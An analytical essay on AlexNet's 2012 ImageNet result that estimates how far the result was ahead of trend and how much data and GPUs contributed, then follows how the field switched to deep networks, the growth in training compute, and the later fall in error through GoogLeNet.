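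|---|---|---|
| Runner-up, hand-designed features | not given | 26.2% |
| One network, contest pictures only | 40.7% | 18.2% |
| Five networks averaged, contest pictures only | 38.1% | 16.4% |
| One network, trained first on all of ImageNet | 39.0% | 16.6% |
| All seven networks averaged | 36.7% | 15.3% |

Averaging five similar networks cut the top-5 error by 1.8 points without new images. Pre-training on all of ImageNet cut a single network's error by 1.6 points, but the pre-trained networks also had a sixth convolutional layer, so the extra images may not account for the whole gain. Averaging the two pre-trained networks with the other five cut the five-network error by a further 1.1 points. Part of that gain would have come from averaging seven networks instead of five, even without the extra data.

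A single network trained only on the contest's own pictures was already 8.0 points ahead of the runner-up, nearly three quarters of the final lead. The extra data widened the lead somewhat, but training on twelve times as many pictures reduced a single network's error by only about 9% in relative terms.

### How error falls with more labelled pictures

Although the outside pictures helped little, AlexNet would probably have been less accurate with fewer of the contest's own 1.2 million. Mishkin and colleagues retrained their version of the network on random subsets of them. Top-1 accuracy rose throughout, from 30.5% with 200,000 pictures to 39.3% with 400,000, 42.5% with 600,000, 43.8% with 800,000 and 47.1% with the full set. Even the smallest subset was about ten times the size of the 2010 PASCAL VOC collection, which Hinton had turned down as a test because it was too small.

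They also replaced some labels with random wrong ones. With 32% of the labels wrong, the full set gave 40.1% accuracy, about the same as 400,000 correctly labelled pictures. Wrong labels at that rate thus reduced accuracy about as much as removing two thirds of the pictures, which suggests that the repeated voting used to label ImageNet was worth its cost.

Joel Hestness and colleagues, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), drew a more detailed curve with ResNets, a later and much deeper kind of convolutional network. They trained on between 1 and 800 pictures per category and searched for the best network size at each step. Below about 25 pictures per category, the networks did hardly better than guessing. Above that, the error followed a power law,

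error = α × m^β

where m is the number of training pictures and α is a constant. The exponent β was −0.309 for top-1 error and −0.488 for top-5 error. Doubling the number of pictures therefore cut the top-1 error by about 19% of its value and the top-5 error by about 29%. Going from 100 to 800 pictures per category would cut the top-5 error by nearly two thirds.

The curve for the AlexNet-like network is flatter. Using six times as many pictures cut its top-1 error by 24%, while the ResNet exponent would imply a 43% cut. This is probably because Mishkin's network was too small to make full use of the larger sets. Doubling its width without adding pictures raised accuracy by 6.2 points. Hestness and colleagues avoided this limit by letting the network grow with the data. They found that the best number of weights rose as m^0.573, where m is the number of pictures, so twice as many pictures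 needed about 1.5 times as many weights. If the arithmetic per picture grows in proportion to the number of weights, each doubling of the data about triples the computation needed for training.

These exponents are weak evidence outside the range that Hestness and colleagues tested. The 2021 review *The Shape of Learning Curves* points out that studies of deep networks rarely test the power law statistically or compare it with other curves, and it calls the power law only a good candidate.

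Pictures from outside the test's own categories help much less. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues trained a 101-layer ResNet on 300 million pictures from a Google collection, more than 200 times as many as in the ImageNet contest. Software had assigned the labels, and about 20% of them were wrong. After further training on the contest's pictures, the network's top-5 error was 5.3%, compared with 6.1% for the same network trained on the contest's pictures alone. That is a 13% cut, less than half of what doubling the contest's own pictures would bring under the power law. The extra pictures are probably worth more than this figure suggests, because the team ran out of time after four of ten planned passes, which took two months on 50 GPUs.

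Sun and colleagues found that performance on several other vision tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each tenfold increase added a similar number of points. The gain again depended on network size. In locating objects, the extra data added 1.87 points for a 50-layer network and 3 points for a 152-layer one. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a survey of this and similar work, reports that limited network size held back the results in every study it covers.

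The most telling experiment on what data contributed to the 2012 result used a small dataset. Zeiler and Fergus trained their modified AlexNet from scratch on Caltech 101, Fei-Fei Li's earlier collection, using 30 pictures per category. Training took 17 minutes, so computing power was no obstacle. The network was right 46.5% of the time, against 84.3% for the best system with hand-designed features. When they kept the layers already trained on ImageNet and retrained only the last one on Caltech's pictures, accuracy was 86.5%.

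A smaller network might have done better with so few pictures, so the 38-point deficit probably exaggerates the problem. Still, with GPUs but no ImageNet, the Toronto team would have had little chance of showing that learned features were better on varied photographs of everyday objects.

### Why the rival entries did not improve

Other teams in 2012 also had the contest's 1.2 million labelled pictures, and their scores were close. ImageNet's results list shows entries from three groups with error rates between 26.9% and 27.1%, just behind the runner-up's 26.2%. Most of these systems fed Fisher vectors to linear classifiers, the approach that had won in 2011. Oxford's basic version had an error rate of 27.3%, and adding a second stage of classifiers reduced it only to 27.0%. The runner-up, a team called ISI, added up the scores from four kinds of hand-designed features.

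More labelled pictures could improve such systems only a little, because the labels affected only the final stage. In AlexNet, misclassifying a picture of a leopard during training slightly changed every layer, including the filters that detect edges.

GPUs could not have improved these systems much, for a similar reason. A faster chip would have computed the same descriptors and much the same classifier in less time. Teams could have used the saved time for longer vectors or more kinds of features, but someone would still have had to design each new feature by hand. Russakovsky and colleagues credit GPUs and efficient code with letting researchers train networks directly on images, without a hand-tuned series of stages.

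In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues attributed the difference to scaling, arguing that learning improves more with added data and computation than careful hand-engineering does. The breadth of the win supports this explanation, though they had an obvious interest in it. According to ImageNet's analysis of the 2012 contest, SuperVision beat ISI on nearly all of the 1,000 categories. A lucky choice of features for dogs or vehicles would have produced a less uniform advantage.

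### Why there is no unique split between GPUs and data

A university team in 2012 needed both GPUs and a large labelled dataset. Even together, these were not sufficient, since the Toronto network without dropout had both and still lost to hand-designed features. The percentage of the gain attributed to each depends on the order in which one adds them.

As an invented example, suppose a network is 40% accurate with few pictures and a slow processor. More pictures alone raise its accuracy to 45%, a GPU alone raises it to 42%, and both together raise it to 80%. Adding the pictures first credits them with 5 points and the GPU with 35, while adding the GPU first credits it with 2 points and the pictures with 38. In their study of later progress, Erdil and Besiroglu handle this dependence on order by averaging over every possible order, a method called the Shapley value. Here the average gives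 21.5 points to the pictures and 18.5 to the GPU. This is a fair convention, but 33 of the 40 points gained still come from having both at once.

The method also needs a result for every combination, and the published experiments do not include all of them for AlexNet. Mishkin and colleagues come closest. Their full network scored 47.1% when trained on all the pictures and 30.5% when trained on a sixth of them, and a quarter-width network trained on all of them scored 25.6%. They did not train the quarter-width network on a sixth of the pictures. Even if they had, the split would depend on how severe each cut was. Halving the width lowered the score by only 5.5 points, and removing a third of the pictures lowered it by only 3.3.

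## How large the 2012 jump was

AlexNet's score in 2012 was about four years ahead of the trend set by the two earlier ImageNet contests. The estimate is three, four or six years depending on how the error rate is scaled, and all three fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. But a trend based on two results is unreliable, and modest changes to the earlier rate of progress can push the estimate past ten years.

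### The calculation on three scales

The calculation needs only the winning top-5 errors, which Russakovsky and colleagues list as 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. Dividing the 2012 gain by the previous year's gain, then subtracting the one year that passed, gives:

- **Raw error:** (25.8 − 16.4) ÷ (28.2 − 25.8) − 1 = 9.4 ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 2.9 years
- **Logarithm:** ln(25.8/16.4) ÷ ln(28.2/25.8) − 1 = 0.453 ÷ 0.0889 − 1 ≈ 4.1 years
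- **Reciprocal:** (1/0.164 − 1/0.258) ÷ (1/0.258 − 1/0.282) − 1 = 2.222 ÷ 0.330 − 1 ≈ 5.7 years

On average, the 2010 winner made one mistake every 3.5 pictures, the 2011 winner one every 3.9, and AlexNet one every 6.1. These figures are the reciprocals of the programs' error rates.

Extending the earlier trend by a year predicts a 2012 result between 23.4% and 23.8%, depending on the scale. AlexNet reached 16.4%, about seven points better. The old methods would have reached 16.4% in 2015 if the trend is extended on the raw scale, in 2016 on the logarithmic scale, and in 2018 on the reciprocal scale.

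AI Impacts prefers the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate to the raw rate, because cutting the rate by the same amount gets harder as errors become rare. It isn't possible to tell from the data which of the two is better, since either kind of curve fits any two points exactly.

### How much depends on the earlier trend

The table shows the size of the discontinuity in years under different assumptions. For the 15.3% entry, the Toronto team also used labelled pictures from outside the contest.

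| Assumption | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.4% entry | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 15.3% entry | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 16.4% entry, earlier progress half as fast | 6.8 | 9.2 | 12.5 |
| 15.3% entry, earlier progress half as fast | 7.8 | 10.7 | 15.1 |

The 16.4% entry is the fairer comparison because it used only the contest's own pictures, though the choice of entry changes little. The earlier rate of progress matters much more. If the 2010 winner had scored 27.2% instead of 28.2%, the reciprocal figure would reach ten years. On the logarithmic scale, a 2010 score of 26.9% would bring the figure to ten years.

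Luck in the choice of test pictures probably can't explain a difference that large. Russakovsky and colleagues give the 2012 runner-up's error a margin of about half a percentage point either way, at 99.9% confidence. If the 2010 and 2011 scores are equally precise, sampling error in both could raise the reciprocal figure to between eight and nine years.

The change of categories after the first contest is a more serious problem. The 321 categories the organisers dropped included "New Zealand beach", because it is hard to draw a box around a beach. If programs got the dropped categories wrong three percentage points more often than their replacements, the swap alone would have cut the winning error by about one point. Real progress would then have been only 1.4 points, and the reciprocal figure would be almost ten years. If the replacements were harder by the same amount, the figure would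 be four years.

### Whether hand-designed features had stalled

The 2012 results also give a direct reason to halve the earlier rate of improvement. The best system with hand-designed features had an error rate of 26.2% that year, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. Without AlexNet, the best result would have improved by 2.4 points in two years, or 1.2 points a year. If this better reflects the old methods' pace, the jump equals nine years of progress on the logarithmic scale and twelve and a half on the reciprocal scale.

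Individual teams' results were mixed. Xerox, the 2011 winner, entered again in 2012 with French partners and did worse, with an error of 27.1%. The University of Amsterdam improved from 31.0% to 29.6%. The University of Tokyo group that came second in 2012 had scored 44.6% in 2010 and 36.0% in 2011. Its error fell by 9.8 points in 2012, slightly more than the 9.4 points by which AlexNet beat the old record. But the Tokyo group was catching up by using Fisher vectors, the method Xerox had already won with, and catching up is easier than setting a record.

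The 2012 test may also have been harder, since the organisers had added 90 dog breeds. If that explains all of Xerox's decline, hand-designed features did not improve that year, and AlexNet's gain, adjusted for the harder test, was 10.7 points instead of 9.4. With the earlier rate unchanged, the three figures become 3.5, 4.6 and 6.3 years.

Hand-designed features were still improving elsewhere. PASCAL VOC, an older contest with 20 categories, held its last round in 2012. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by its organisers Everingham, Eslami and colleagues (2014), reports that the classification winner used a fairly standard system of hand-designed features and a support vector machine. It beat the previous year's winning entries in every category except potted plants. One flat year on ImageNet, where the test had just changed, is weak evidence of a stall, so the original rate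 is still a slightly better guess.

### A second measure: finding objects in PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC also provides a longer trend, in a task called object detection. A detection program has to find every object of a given kind in a picture and draw a box around each one. To count as correct, a box must overlap the true one sufficiently:

overlap = area covered by both boxes ÷ area covered by either box

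The overlap has to exceed 50%. If a program draws five boxes around the same dog, one counts as correct and the other four as mistakes. The program also gives each box a confidence score, and the organisers rank the boxes by that score. Its average precision for dogs is high if it finds most of the dogs and few wrong boxes rank above the right ones. The final score, mean average precision, is the average over all 20 categories.

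The winning scores from 2007 to 2012 were 17%, 23%, 28%, 37%, 41% and 41% (Kovashka, 2018, *Object Recognition*, lecture slides), so progress had slowed by the end. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) attributes the small gains of 2010–2012 to combining many systems and making minor changes to methods that already worked.

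Researchers at the 2012 ImageNet workshop argued about whether AlexNet's success would carry over to object detection. Girshick and colleagues tested this with a program, R-CNN. An existing algorithm proposes about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to 227 × 227 pixels and feeds it to a copy of AlexNet, which turns it into 4,096 numbers. A linear classifier for each category then uses those numbers to score the region. PASCAL VOC had too few labelled pictures to train such a large network from scratch, so the team first trained it on the ImageNet contest's pictures and then adjusted it on PASCAL's. The adjustment alone added 8 points to R-CNN's PASCAL score.

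R-CNN scored 53.3% on the 2012 test, about 12 points above the winner of that year's contest. How far ahead of schedule it came depends on which earlier years represent the trend. The logarithm and reciprocal in the table are calculated from the shortfall from a perfect score, which fell from 59% to 46.7%.

| Earlier trend | Points per year | Raw score | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
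| 2007 to 2011, counting two years elapsed | 6.0 | 0.1 years | 0.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 2007 to 2012, counting one year elapsed | 4.8 | 1.6 years | 2.4 years | 3.6 years |
| 2010 to 2012, counting one year elapsed | 2.0 | 5.2 years | 6.1 years | 7.3 years |

R-CNN matched the first of these trends almost exactly. A straight line from 17% in 2007 through 41% in 2011 reaches 53% in 2013, so R-CNN made up for one flat year and returned detection to its earlier pace. The last trend extends the slowdown indefinitely, which makes R-CNN look like a jump of five to seven years. A trend based only on 2011 and 2012 would show no progress, so any later gain would count as infinitely many years early.

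These figures date R-CNN to November 2013, when the paper first appeared. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2019) dates it to 2014, which would shrink every figure. The earlier trend is also rough, because the test images changed over the years and the organisers changed the formula for average precision in 2010.

Using one fixed set of pictures avoids those changes but can exaggerate the jump. Zou and colleagues describe a rise from 33.7% to 58.5% on the 2007 pictures, a gain of almost 25 points. The 33.7% is the score of the deformable part model, a well-known older program that finds a car by looking for its wheels, windows and body. By 2013 that program was no longer the best. On the 2010 pictures it scored 33.4%, while R-CNN scored 53.7%, about 13 points above its strongest rival's 40.4%.

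The learned features made a large difference. An Amsterdam program that examined regions from the same algorithm as R-CNN, but described them with SIFT and similar features, scored 35.1% on the 2010 pictures. R-CNN scored 50.2% without its final box-adjustment step. Most of the 15-point gap came from replacing hand-designed features with learned ones, though the learned features also benefited from ImageNet's labels.

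Detection kept improving quickly afterwards. Zou and colleagues report that two successors to R-CNN reached 70.0% and 73.2% on the 2007 pictures in 2015. According to slides from a 2015 tutorial on Caffe, the software library that R-CNN used, scores rose 1.8-fold in under two years once convolutional networks arrived, or at least 34% a year. The winning scores had grown 2.4-fold between 2007 and 2012, or about 19% a year. Progress seems to have sped up, although the slides' starting point was low after the plateau.

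R-CNN contains AlexNet, so it isn't an independent second breakthrough. But R-CNN allows the same change of method to be compared with six earlier results instead of two, and the jump is still less than ten years on every trend that shows any progress.

### AlexNet beside ships, bridges and bombs

AI Impacts made the AlexNet calculation as part of a wider search for sudden progress in the history of technology. It examined 38 trends, including the lengths of bridges, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the ratings of chess programs. It found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of the trends, and at least one of a hundred years or more in 15 of those. The other 18 trends, including image recognition and chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, had no jump of ten years or more.

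The biggest jumps were far larger than AlexNet's. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in message speed, and nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per unit of weight. Ten events produced jumps of at least a century that the researchers judged robust.

The researchers looked for cases likely to show jumps, so their results don't imply that half of all technologies see a ten-year jump. According to AI Impacts' account of the method, they collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They favoured the cases that looked most promising and had usable data, and therefore describe their results as a loose upper bound on how often such jumps occur.

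This selection makes AlexNet's result a little more informative, because its jump fell short of ten years even in a collection assembled to find jumps. The researchers found 88 jumps of ten years or more and judged only 20 of them robust. Even if they had estimated AlexNet's jump at twelve years, they probably wouldn't have judged it robust, because they had only two earlier results to compare it with.

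### A prior from a less selective list

Estimating how common discontinuities are in general requires a sample of technologies that were not chosen for having them. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere (2020) took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, read briefly about each, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. Nineteen seemed to have had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had not. Sempere judged the discontinuity to be big for 12 of the 50 technologies (24%).

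This definition of "big" is looser than AI Impacts' standard. AI Impacts had found a large and robust jump in 32% of its trends, so Sempere assumed that about a third of the 12 would pass a similar check. That leaves 4 of the 50 technologies, which Sempere rounds to a 10% chance that a given technology ever has a large, robust discontinuity. Sempere raised the estimate to 30% for AI, partly because GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a discontinuity. Sempere calls this adjustment unprincipled and likely to change with more thought.

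An AI Impacts researcher objected in the comments that the 32% figure should not be used in the calculation. It is the success rate among cases that had already passed two rounds of selection, and Sempere's 12 had not been selected the same way. The two lists shared eight technologies. Leaving out one doubtful case, AI Impacts had found large and robust jumps in three of the seven that Sempere considered big, or about 42%. Sempere replied, correctly, that eight cases are too few to distinguish 42% from 32%. With either figure, the estimate for all technologies stays near 10%.

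Sempere also compared broad fields such as robotics with narrow ones such as condoms, since broad fields might have more discontinuities simply because they contain more technologies. AI would be a broad field. Big discontinuities appeared in 24% of both groups, and medium ones in 29% of the broad fields and 10% of the narrow ones. These figures are based on one person's quick judgements of 50 cases, so they can show little more than that discontinuities are neither routine nor extremely rare.

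### Is ten years the right threshold?

A common threshold of ten years allows comparisons between very different fields. A high threshold also helps because historical records are patchy. The dates and sizes of old ships or cotton gins are often uncertain, so smaller departures from a trend could easily be noise. The threshold also suits the purpose of the investigation, which is to learn about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers scenarios in which one group gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, or in which a single deployment matters more than any other. Arguably, both require a large discontinuity, much larger than a lead of four years at the old pace in a photo-labelling contest.

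But the ten-year test is much harder to pass in a fast field than in a slow one. At 4.1-fold growth a year, training compute increases about 280-fold in four years. The ImageNet contest ran for only eight years, so a four-year jump covers half of its history. A shipbuilder four years behind could probably still sell ships, but a research group whose method was four years behind had little chance of winning the next contest.

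One commenter on Sempere's post considered a secret AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It might cost $1 trillion, 10,000 times the roughly $100 million cost of the largest AI projects at the time. At the rate training compute was then growing, this would be a jump of slightly under four years. At the slower 4.1-fold rate, it would be about six and a half years, still under the threshold for a discontinuity. The commenter took this as a reason to expect fewer discontinuities in AI, since even such an implausible project would not count as one. It seems at least as good a reason to doubt the threshold, because governments and rival companies would want to know about a trillion-dollar secret project.

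The same commenter argued for separating jumps caused by sudden spending from those caused by a new technique, since people can often see that a leap in spending is unlikely. Another commenter replied that spending caused some of the jumps in AI Impacts' collection. AlexNet's jump came from technique. Its hardware was cheap, so no one could have predicted the jump by forecasting research budgets.

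Another commenter rejected the whole approach, arguing that with enough hindsight and time in the archives, a researcher can find a smooth curve behind almost anything, including the Industrial Revolution or the coronavirus pandemic. The commenter thought the test should be whether people outside the small group watching the curve had time to react. Progress in shipbuilding, for example, may have looked continuous in Europe but not to the Aztecs. Sempere answered with the example of wartime radar, which had improved through several versions. Sempere had still counted it as a discontinuity because it improved so quickly that German submarines became much less effective.

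This objection is stronger against the word "continuous" than against the measurement. The ImageNet scores gave computer vision researchers who worked on hand-designed features little warning, and a four-year jump was enough to put their methods well behind. But lowering the threshold to four years for AI alone would make AlexNet a discontinuity by definition, and the figure of 20 trends in 38 would no longer be a fair comparison. A fair count would apply the lower threshold to the ships and bridges too, and many more of them would qualify. Forecasters can avoid the problem by using the estimate of about four years directly and asking what a gain of that size would do in the field they are studying.

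## 2012 to 2014: how quickly the field switched to deep networks

AlexNet's score was about four years ahead of trend, but vision researchers changed their methods far more abruptly. One team in six used a convolutional network to classify photographs in the 2012 ImageNet contest, and at least 13 in 18 did a year later. Companies also began to spend heavily on deep learning, although the computing power used for training had probably started to grow faster around 2010, before AlexNet.

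### Who used convolutional networks

The 2012 results published by ImageNet list 16 entries for classifying photographs. Only AlexNet's two used a convolutional network.

| Year | Teams in the contest | Teams using convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | none |
| 2011 | 4 | none |
| 2012 | 6 | 1 |
| 2013 | 24 | at least 13 of the 18 that classified photographs |
| 2014 | 36 | almost all |

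The team totals come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the 2013 count mostly from the teams' own descriptions in ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*.

Newcomers account for much of the change. Of the five teams that lost to AlexNet in 2012, the two with members from Xerox did not return. Oxford entered a slightly smaller version of AlexNet, alone and combined with its older methods. Amsterdam added a convolutional network to its object detection entry. The Tokyo group, which had come second, kept its Fisher vectors and cut its error from 26.2% to 24.4%.

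Researchers were leaving a method that was still improving. The best 2013 entry without a neural network, from the National University of Singapore, had an error of 22.4%. The best error with hand-designed features had fallen by 5.8 percentage points in three years, or 1.9 a year. At that pace it would have matched AlexNet's 16.4% around 2016, which agrees well with the estimate that AlexNet was four years ahead.

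Switching did not require a large team or much hardware. The 2013 winner, the company Clarifai, listed a single team member, Matthew Zeiler, who trained a network for ten days on one graphics card. But copying the general design did not guarantee a good result. A team from Beijing and the telecoms company Orange trained a network with AlexNet's arrangement of layers for a week and got an error rate of 25.2%, barely better than the 2011 winner. A Saint Petersburg team replaced the last layer of its network and got an error rate of 99.5%, no better than random guessing.

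Object detection took a year longer to switch. A team from Amsterdam won the 2013 ImageNet detection contest with a score of 22.6%, using mostly hand-designed colour features and a convolutional network only to adjust its detection scores. A University of Toronto team that relied on convolutional networks scored 11.5%. R-CNN appeared in November 2013, and two teams that simply adopted it scored about 30% in the 2014 contest.

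### The workshop in Florence

Krizhevsky presented AlexNet to a standing-room-only audience at a computer vision conference in Florence in October 2012. Fei-Fei Li had planned to stay home in California with her baby but flew over when she saw the scores. She had thought of neural networks as a "dusty artifact", according to Understanding AI, and her first reaction was disbelief. Yann LeCun stood up after the talk and called the result "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision".

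An anonymous vision researcher gave a less reverent account in an interview for *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018). Senior people in the audience protested that the method could not work for certain kinds of recognition. Someone asked whether the network would still recognise an object that had moved within the picture. Krizhevsky did not understand the question, the researcher recalled, and LeCun answered it for him. Li then asked LeCun whether these networks differed much from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. LeCun replied that they were exactly the same and had won all the competitions.

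The interview took place more than five years after the event, and the researcher remembered AlexNet as having 100 million parameters instead of 60 million, so the interview is better evidence of the mood than of anyone's exact words. Shared filters and pooling make the network less sensitive to small shifts, which is a good technical answer to the question about movement and may be the one LeCun gave.

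Two other objections were harder to answer that afternoon. One was that success at labelling photographs might not carry over to finding objects in them. R-CNN showed a year later that it did. The other was that nobody could explain why the network worked. The interviewed researcher described colleagues who thought they should understand and be able to justify every feature they used, and who watched about ten years of refinement go "out the window". AlexNet's supporters never really answered this objection. In 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy in an award speech at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. LeCun replied that rejecting working methods because theory has not caught up is like looking for lost keys only under the street light.

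### What companies paid

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a shell company so that a large technology firm could buy it and hire them. Google bought it for $44 million within months of the 2012 ImageNet contest. Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to start a research laboratory, and Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014.

AlexNet was probably not the only reason for the Google purchase. Google had founded a deep learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, and Android phones already used deep networks for speech recognition. A month after the Florence workshop, the *New York Times* reported startling gains from deep learning in speech and drug discovery as well as vision.

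Two sources give figures for AI investment, but neither goes back before 2011, so they cannot show whether investment sped up after AlexNet. VentureBeat puts worldwide funding for AI start-ups at $670 million in 2011 and $36 billion in 2020, an average growth of 56% a year. The figures that Hernandez and Brown quote begin at $7 billion in 2012. Funding is unlikely to have grown tenfold in one year, so the two sets of figures must be measuring different things.

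### Training compute

The record for training compute is longer. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated how many operations developers used to train 123 well-known systems from 1952 to early 2022. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute in each era to get a doubling time. A doubling time of d months means compute grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year.

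| Period | Doubling time | 95% range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2009 | 21.3 months | 17 to 29 months | 1.5-fold |
| 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4 to 9 months | 4.3-fold |

Ten years of growth multiplies compute about 50-fold at the first rate and about two-million-fold at the second, a clear change of slope. The first rate roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If chips kept improving at about that rate, developers must have supplied the rest of the growth, nearly threefold a year, mainly by using more chips or running them for longer. Both raise the cost of training. Sevilla and colleagues quote estimates of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017, and $4.6 million for the language model GPT-3 in 2020.

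The faster growth has continued. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues cited growth of 4.1-fold a year, or a doubling every 5.9 months. Estimates over shorter periods have varied more. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, using only 15 systems. Sevilla and colleagues think they combined two groups of systems, because in late 2015 a few companies began training models with roughly a hundred times the usual compute. At a doubling every 5.7 months, a hundredfold increase would take about three years.

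### Did AlexNet cause the faster growth?

The timing suggests that AlexNet did not start the faster growth in training compute. Sevilla and colleagues see no obvious break in the data at AlexNet, and they find that compute doubled every 5.6 months if the new period begins in 2010 and every 5.7 months if it begins in 2012. They prefer 2010. By then several groups were training large models on GPUs, and a few deep networks were already beating rival methods. One Swiss network had nine hidden layers, more than AlexNet.

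Their fitted lines give some further support for the earlier date. The line through the systems up to 2009 reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations when extended two more years. When they include the seven systems from 2010 and 2011, the line ends at 3 × 10¹⁵, about seven times higher. So those seven systems, all older than AlexNet, must on the whole have been well above the old trend.

Seven systems are not many, though, and the older trend rests on only 19 systems spread over 58 years. Fame and citations were also among the criteria for including a system, so forgotten ones are missing. The doubling time after 2010 depends mostly on systems built after AlexNet, which make up 91 of the 98. A brief spurt in 2010 and 2011 might have faded if AlexNet had not led companies to pay for larger models. The most plausible reading is that AlexNet joined an acceleration that had already begun and then helped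 to keep it funded, though its effect on funding is much harder to test than the timing.

### Why one contest could settle the matter

A contest had settled a dispute in AI before. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the practice to DARPA, the US military's research agency, where in 1985 Allen Sears proposed judging speech recognition programs by their accuracy on recordings that had not been used to develop them. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach to speech recognition as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not changed their minds. The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants, and a program based on statistics narrowly beat one based on hand-written rules. This could have been luck, but the next year five more teams joined and the statistical program won easily.

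By 2012 such tests, called benchmarks, were the normal way to judge work in machine learning. Koch and Peterson report that a record score had become almost a requirement for publication at the main conferences. Researchers who disliked neural networks had therefore already accepted the standard by which their own methods lost. Cardon and his co-authors similarly describe successful prediction as a new "referee" that the supporters of neural networks brought into the debate. Entrants in the contest got no marks for being able to explain their methods, so the strongest objection raised in Florence could not affect the result.

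The ImageNet contest result was also unusually hard to dispute. The test labels were hidden, so nobody could accuse the Toronto team of tuning its network to them, and a lead of about ten points was far too large to be luck. Earlier successes on the handwritten digits of MNIST had persuaded fewer people and, according to Cardon and colleagues, did not overcome support for rival methods such as support vector machines.

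Sceptics could also check the result. Researchers at Berkeley rebuilt AlexNet and entered it in the 2013 contest under the name decaf. Their single network had an error of 19.2%, compared with 18.2% for a single network from Toronto, and they attributed the difference to leaving out the random colour changes during training. They made their code public, so other groups could start from a working program.

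Koch and Peterson go further and argue that deep learning took over without any major intellectual advance, because it could make better use of large datasets and fast chips than its rivals could. They overstate the case when they call AlexNet nearly identical in design to LeCun's 1989 network, since the Toronto group's earlier network lost to hand-designed features when trained without dropout. But their explanation of why the switch was so complete is convincing. When success means a record score, a researcher's safest course is to slightly improve the model that holds the current record. They estimate that publications on neural networks rose sharply in 2013 while those on other methods stayed level, so the other methods' share of a fast-growing field shrank.

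### The slower change outside the contest

Koch and Peterson also think that histories of AI overstate the importance of the 2012 contest, since similar changes were under way on other image collections and in language processing. Speech recognition is the clearest case. In 2009 Li Deng, Dong Yu and Hinton organised a workshop on deep learning for speech. By early 2012, months before the ImageNet result, four leading speech laboratories agreed that deep networks would bring major advances.

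The usual date for the switch also rests partly on accounts by deep learning's pioneers. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) counts 2013 as the first year of the new era, partly because LeCun, Bengio and Hinton named AlexNet as the catalyst in their review of the field. LeCun, Bengio and others also founded ICLR, a deep learning conference, that year. Hinton told VentureBeat that nearly all computer vision research had switched by 2013, whereas in 2007 a conference would not have wanted two papers on deep learning. The contest entries support his claim for image classification, but less so for detection, where hand-designed features still won in 2013.

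Even the direction of the earlier trend depends on what neural networks are compared with. In Koch and Peterson's history, they lost ground to other learning methods in the late 1990s and 2000s. Cardon and colleagues find that neural networks overtook symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules, in the mid-1990s and stayed ahead. Both findings can be true, because only Koch and Peterson compare neural networks with support vector machines.

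Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), believes that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or might still not have accepted it. The second possibility is unlikely, because speech researchers changed their minds within about three years without ImageNet. In vision, the Toronto group's earlier network had already beaten hand-designed features on ImageNet pictures. Without AlexNet's win, vision researchers would probably have switched a few years later, and more gradually.

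## From AlexNet to ResNet: the further fall in ImageNet error

Vision researchers' scores kept improving quickly after they switched to convolutional networks. The winning error in the ImageNet contest fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 3.57% in 2015, when ResNet won, and to 2.25% in 2017. If each halving of the error counts as equal progress, AlexNet's win started a period of faster progress, and the improvements in 2014 and 2015 were larger than AlexNet's. ResNet was only about five months ahead of the previous trend.

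### Clarifai and GoogLeNet

Clarifai, which won in 2013 with an error of 11.7%, stayed close to AlexNet's approach. Russakovsky and colleagues describe its entry as an average of several large convolutional networks. Matthew Zeiler chose their designs with the help of the technique he and Rob Fergus had used to study AlexNet's filters. Averaging contributed little, since one of the networks alone had an error of 12.5%.

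Google's GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an error of 6.66%. It processed each part of the picture at several scales at once, and it included small extra layers that reduced the amount of arithmetic. For example, applying 256 new 3 × 3 filters to the outputs of 256 earlier filters takes about 590,000 multiplications at each position. If a small layer first condenses the 256 outputs to 64, the total falls to about 164,000. Such savings allowed GoogLeNet to be both deeper and wider.

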